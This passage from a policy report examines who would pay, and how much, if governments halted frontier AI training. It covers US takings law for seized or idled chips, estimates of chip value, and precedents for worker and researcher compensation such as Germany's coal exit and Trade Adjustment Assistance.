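Given the record of climate finance, it makes sense to test what happens if donors lose interest. If contributions fell by 70%, the fund would receive $2.1 billion a year, and the reserve would cover the gap for nearly three years. After that, the remaining contributions would just cover inspections and the shared chips, and the grants would stop. Donors to the ozone fund recently used unspent money to help justify smaller contributions, so the treaty would have to forbid donors from counting the reserve towards what they owe.

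Donors might also exaggerate what they give. An American company could value free access to its model at the full subscription price, even if providing it cost a tenth as much. The fund should count such gifts at what they cost to provide, and should not count loans at face value.

The fund would fail as compensation for lost income. It would cover less than 15% of the $48 billion, and the grants would come to about $1.20 a year for each of four billion people. Yasuní and the climate funds give little reason to expect donors to fill a larger fund, even if it might look fairer. Poorer countries might do better to ask for less money and secure benefits that donors can't easily withdraw, such as downloaded models and power lines.

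The fund also wouldn't be enough to persuade a state that could build superintelligence by itself to join. In the three-state example, B needed at least $10 billion a year to join and could expect $35 billion, five times the whole fund. A would have to negotiate that payment separately, and the poorer members would soon learn that B was paid much more than they were because it was dangerous.

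## Compensating owners and workers within a country

A government that joins a halt also has to decide what it owes its own citizens. In the United States, the Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without "just compensation", so a company that loses its chips can sue. Researchers whose field becomes illegal generally can't sue, because employees don't own their jobs. Shareholders generally can't sue over a fall in the share price either, because the chips belong to the company. Both groups would have to persuade Congress to pay them.

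### When the government has to pay for property

American courts are strictest when the government takes possession of something, or makes the owner let someone else occupy it. They then order payment however small the intrusion is and however good the reason for it. Vann (2023), in *The Takings Clause of the Constitution*, describes a law that made landlords accept cable television equipment on their buildings. The equipment took up about one and a half cubic feet, and in 1982 the Supreme Court still called it a taking. (New York's standard payment to landlords was one dollar.)

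This rule covers movable property as well as land. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the U.S. government had ordered raisin growers to give up 47% of their crop one year to keep the market stable. The Supreme Court ruled that the government has to pay when it takes someone's car or raisins, just as when it takes their home. It normally owes the market value on the day of the taking.

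Courts treat restrictions on how owners use their property more leniently. If a rule leaves land with no economically beneficial use, the government must pay, though landowners very rarely win on this ground. Chip owners would have even less chance, because in the raisin case the U.S. Supreme Court repeated an earlier warning that owners of movable goods should expect that a new regulation might make those goods worthless.

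Most restrictions destroy only part of a property's value. In those cases, courts weigh how much the owner loses, whether the rule upsets reasonable expectations the owner relied on when investing, and what kind of action the government took. Vann gives the leading example, a 1978 case in which New York City had refused to let the owner of Grand Central Terminal build a 53-storey office tower on top of it. The city owed the owner nothing, partly because the station could still earn a reasonable return.

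### Moving chips, switching them off and banning training runs

Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States could bring scattered chips into monitored sites through eminent domain, the government's power to buy property from unwilling owners. Owners would have a good claim to compensation even if they kept remote access, because officials would have taken their chips to someone else's building. But the amount might be small if the chips were back in use within weeks.

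Owners of data centres that stayed in place would have weaker claims. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that California had taken property by letting union organisers onto farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year, but said that ordinary health and safety inspections generally aren't takings. Scher and colleagues point out that the government already keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant. A monitoring device fixed permanently to a company's chips looks more like the cable equipment, and the company might receive about as much compensation.

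For chips that have to be switched off, the closest precedent is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co* (1958). In October 1942 the government ordered most American gold mines to close, hoping that their machinery and miners would go to copper mines and other war work. The owners sued and won in a lower court, but the Supreme Court ruled that the government owed them nothing because it had never occupied or used the mines. However, the Court held that the government did have to pay when it seized a coal mine in 1943 and ran it to avert a strike.

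So owners would probably get nothing if the government ordered them to turn off their chips, but full value if it confiscated the same chips and used them. Owners could argue that the gold-mine case doesn't apply, because the Court relied heavily on the demands of war and the order lasted less than three years, after which the gold was still in the ground. A chip that sits idle for ten years is worth very little. The government could cite a 1928 case in which the Court let Virginia cut down cedar trees without paying for them, because they carried a disease that was killing apple orchards.

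A company that had to cancel a training run would have the weakest claim. It would keep its chips, existing models and customers, much as the railway company kept its station. Profits from a future superintelligence wouldn't count toward compensation, because the Court has long excluded an owner's "speculative schemes."

Trade secrets are a more likely source of claims, because the draft treaty would make developers show inspectors their code and data. Vann describes a 1984 case about pesticides in which the Court found that the government takes property if it reveals trade secrets it had promised to keep confidential. The government could therefore owe more compensation for a leak by inspectors than for the ban itself.

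### What 10,000 chips are worth

Suppose a company owns 10,000 H100 chips at 50 small sites. At the 2025 price given in the draft treaty, $500,000 for 16 chips, they cost about $312 million new. Many companies write off AI chips evenly over six years. By that method, these chips lose about $52 million in value a year and are worth about $208 million after two years.

In October 2026, companies were renting H100s for $2.74 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The table is based on that rent and on the assumptions that moving the chips would put them out of use for two weeks and that 40% of their value comes from being able to train models.

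| What the government does | Owner's loss | Likely compensation |
|---|---|---|
| Moves the chips to a monitored site | $9 million in rent | Up to $9 million |
| Lets them run models but not train | $83 million | Probably nothing |
| Orders them off for good | $208 million | Probably nothing |
| Confiscates them | $208 million | $208 million |

A government that wanted to save money would leave the chips idle instead of buying them and lending them to hospitals. Congress could remove that incentive by requiring that owners be paid the same share of their loss whether the chips are idled or bought.

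The $208 million is an accounting figure, but a court would look for a market price, which can change quickly. Philpot reports in *Used GPUs for AI* that used H100s sold for as much as $50,000 each during the shortage of mid-2024, then dropped sharply. At that price, the same 10,000 chips would have been worth $500 million.

Rents are an uncertain guide too. Resale prices for AI chips in March 2026 were 18% above their July 2024 level by Barkr's index, although H100 rents had fallen by 60–70% from their 2024 peak. The $2.74 rent that EconoTimes reports comes from completed deals, while the median advertised rent was $3.53. In court, an owner would cite the higher advertised rent and the government would cite the deals. Better evidence may come from the new marketplace described in SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026), where buyers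 have asked for up to tens of thousands of chips at a time.

The useful life of a chip is also hard to predict. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* explains that an old chip becomes almost worthless once its electricity and cooling cost more than it earns, whatever the company's accounts show. Financial analysts used to criticise companies for writing chips off over six years, but SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that rental prices then recovered. Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* reports that one cloud company has rented out chips from 2020 on contracts that run into 2029.

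A halt would lower chip rents, but existing chips would also become obsolete more slowly because the halt would ban the design of better ones. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* argues that demand for running freely downloadable models already keeps older chips useful, and a halt would let people keep running these models. If the company's chips kept 90% of their value instead of 60%, its loss would fall from $83 million to $21 million.

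Compensation could depend as much on the order of events as on the chips' age. American courts usually ignore a fall in price that the seizure itself causes. But if a worldwide training ban had already cut the chips' value to $125 million before the government confiscated them, its lawyers could argue that it owed only that amount.

### Paying companies that helped create the danger

Congress could pay owners more than the Constitution requires, but frontier labs have a weak moral claim to the extra money. Their own leaders have warned about the risks, so the labs can hardly call a halt unforeseeable. Under Nozick's principle, most of them would get nothing. A hospital that bought 20 chips to read scans has a better claim, since it did little to create the danger and had less reason to expect a halt.

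The labs' claim is stronger if the government encouraged them to invest. In 2010 Germany extended the working lives of its nuclear power stations, then reversed the decision a few months later, after the Fukushima disaster. Its constitutional court largely upheld the reversal in 2016, but found that the owners deserved some compensation for investments they had made because of the extension before it was reversed. The government settled with them for €2.4 billion in 2021. American officials have urged companies to build data centres quickly, so those companies could make a similar argument.

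Promising compensation in advance would encourage companies to build too much. Let K be the cost of a data centre, R what it brings in without a halt, C the compensation if there is one, and q the chance of a halt. If the building would otherwise be worthless after a halt, the company gains by building when

(1 − q)R + qC > K

Suppose a data centre would cost a company $100 million and bring in $115 million if there is no halt. Without compensation, the company should build only if it thinks the chance of a halt is below 13%. If the government promises to refund the full cost, the company gains by building unless a halt is certain. The extra building would make a halt more expensive, so a government might delay it.

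A cut-off date would help. The government could refuse to pay for anything a company bought after, say, the day a bill to halt training reached Congress. If the government announced the date in advance, companies would rush to buy before then.

There is still a practical case for paying owners who don't seem to deserve it. Someone who expects to lose $500,000 without compensation has a reason to hide their chips instead of declaring them. After a massacre in 1996, Australia banned many rifles and shotguns and bought about 650,000 guns from their owners for roughly A$300 million. Paying small owners to hand over undeclared clusters might be cheaper than searching for the clusters. Frontier labs need less incentive to declare their chips, because their data centres are too big to hide.

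### What past programmes did for workers

Germany has one of the most generous programmes for people who lose from closing an industry. In 2020 it decided to stop burning coal for electricity by 2038, and offered:

- €4.35 billion to the two main companies that mine and burn lignite, or brown coal
- up to €40 billion for coal regions, to spend on things like railways, research institutes and new businesses
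- monthly payments for up to five years to coal workers aged 58 or over who lose their jobs, until they can draw a pension

Only about 20,000 people worked in lignite, so the regional money comes to around €2 million per worker, though it is meant for everyone who lives there. It is too early to tell how many lasting jobs it will create. The European Commission questioned whether the companies were getting more than they needed, because some plants might have closed early anyway. But in 2023 it approved the larger payment, €2.6 billion to RWE.

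Germany held auctions in which owners of hard-coal plants named the price at which they would close them. In the first auction, the maximum bid was €165,000 per megawatt, but the average winning bid was about €66,000. A government could buy chips from small owners in the same way. Regional funds suit AI less well, because a data centre employs few people once it is running and most frontier researchers live in rich cities.

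Trade Adjustment Assistance, an American programme that began in 1962, helped workers who lost their jobs to imports. It paid for training and provided income support for up to 130 weeks, counting ordinary unemployment benefit. Some workers over 50 who took a lower-paid job could instead get half the difference in pay, up to $10,000 over two years. Congress let the programme close to new applicants in July 2022.

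Studies of US Trade Adjustment Assistance disagree about its effect on earnings. An official evaluation in 2012 found that after four years, participants were earning about $3,300 a year less than similar nonparticipants. The economist Benjamin Hyman later took advantage of the fact that some officials approved more applications than others, which made approval partly a matter of luck. He found that approved workers earned about $50,000 more over ten years, though the yearly gain had disappeared by the end. His method is more convincing because people who sign up for retraining may have worse prospects to begin with. A later study by Hyman and two colleagues found that the program's pay top-ups also helped people return to work sooner.

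Pay top-ups would suit construction workers, who can often find other work but at lower wages. If a top-up covered half the difference, an electrician who earned $100,000 on a data centre and now earns $80,000 wiring houses would receive $10,000 a year. If all 4,000 site workers on New York's halted projects took the same pay cut, topping up their pay for two years would cost $80 million. The old programme would have excluded most of them, because it limited top-ups to people over 50 who earned no more than $50,000 in their new job.

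During the pandemic, governments paid employers to keep staff whose work had stopped. Britain covered 80% of their wages, up to £2,500 a month. The scheme supported 11.7 million jobs for about £70 billion, or about £6,000 per job, and unemployment kept falling after it ended. The United States lent small businesses about $800 billion and forgave most of the loans. David Autor and colleagues estimated that this cost roughly $170,000 to $260,000 for each year of employment it saved, since much of the money went to firms that would have kept their staff anyway.

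Wage support works best when the job will come back. It could pay data-centre staff while inspectors registered and moved chips during the first 120 days of a halt. It would be a bad way to help people whose jobs would not return for decades, because it would discourage them from looking for new ones.

### Keeping researchers in peaceful work

Governments have a selfish reason to help researchers who might otherwise work for a country outside the treaty. Scher and colleagues cite the precedent of the International Science and Technology Center, which the United States, Japan, the European Union and Russia created for former Soviet weapons scientists. Over its first decade and a half, the centre spent more than $800 million on about 70,000 scientists and engineers, or roughly $11,000 each.

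Deborah Yarsike Ball and Theodore Gerber surveyed 602 Russian scientists and reported in 2005 that about a fifth would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Iraq or Syria. Those who had received Western grants were less willing to go, but nobody knows how many scientists would have left. Money also went to the wrong people. In a similar programme run by the US Energy Department, American auditors found in 2007 that more than half the scientists on the projects they reviewed had never claimed any weapons experience. Russia left the centre in 2015, after its economy had recovered and its relations with the West had worsened.

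Small grants worked partly because Soviet science had collapsed and many scientists were barely paid. A frontier AI researcher can find other well-paid work, so $11,000 would make little difference. Offering all 5,000 technical staff at the top companies $250,000 a year to work on safety would cost $1.25 billion a year. Concentrating on the few hundred who matter most would be cheaper, but the government might then be paying the largest sums to people who were already rich.

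Closing the labs alone wouldn't move researchers into the work governments want them to do. When the American government shut the gold mines in 1942, the number of miners who moved to copper and similar mines was "disappointingly small", according to the U.S. Supreme Court. A government that wants researchers to work on safety will have to offer them jobs doing so.

None of these programmes would automatically cover data workers abroad, who label text and images or rate a model's answers. Some Kenyans who did this for OpenAI in 2021 took home less than $2 an hour. Many data workers are contractors, so they have no redundancy pay, and they can't vote in the country whose law ends their work. When the labelling platform Remotasks left Kenya in 2024, workers got almost no notice. Giving 100,000 people a year's pay would cost $400 million, at $2 an hour for 2,000 hours each. A government could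 make AI companies pay this as a condition of their contracts with labelling firms.

### Taxpayers or a levy on AI developers

Everyone gains if a halt prevents a catastrophe, which is a good reason for taxpayers to help the people the halt hurts. Rich Americans also pay most of the federal income tax, but a nurse who owns no shares would still help pay for investors' losses. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran 2026) questions using public money to underwrite private technological risk when the technology doesn't clearly provide a public good. Tran is writing about compensation for people whom AI harms, but the objection applies more strongly to owners, because they chose to invest.

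A levy on AI developers would put more of the cost of compensation on the industry, though developers would pass some of it on to customers. The levy would have to start before a halt cut developers' profits. In the United States, a tax on coal finances a fund that pays benefits to miners with black lung disease when their employers can't. As coal production shrank, the fund had to borrow billions of dollars from the Treasury.

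A 1% levy on American spending on data centres and their equipment, collected before a halt, would raise about $8.4 billion a year. The support described above for researchers, builders and data workers would cost about $1.7 billion in its first year. Two years of the levy would pay for that first year and leave about $15 billion, enough to buy nearly half a million H100s at the 2025 price. The levy wouldn't pay for decades of research jobs, which would need ordinary taxes.

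A levy that worked like an insurance premium could also stop compensation from encouraging companies to build. In the earlier example, suppose the chance of a halt is 20%. A promise to refund the $100 million cost is then worth $20 million to the company, which makes it worth building a project that would otherwise lose money. If the company has to pay $20 million for the promise, the project loses money again. Setting the premium would be difficult because the government would have to estimate how likely it was to halt the industry. If it guessed 5%, the company would pay only $5 million and would still build.
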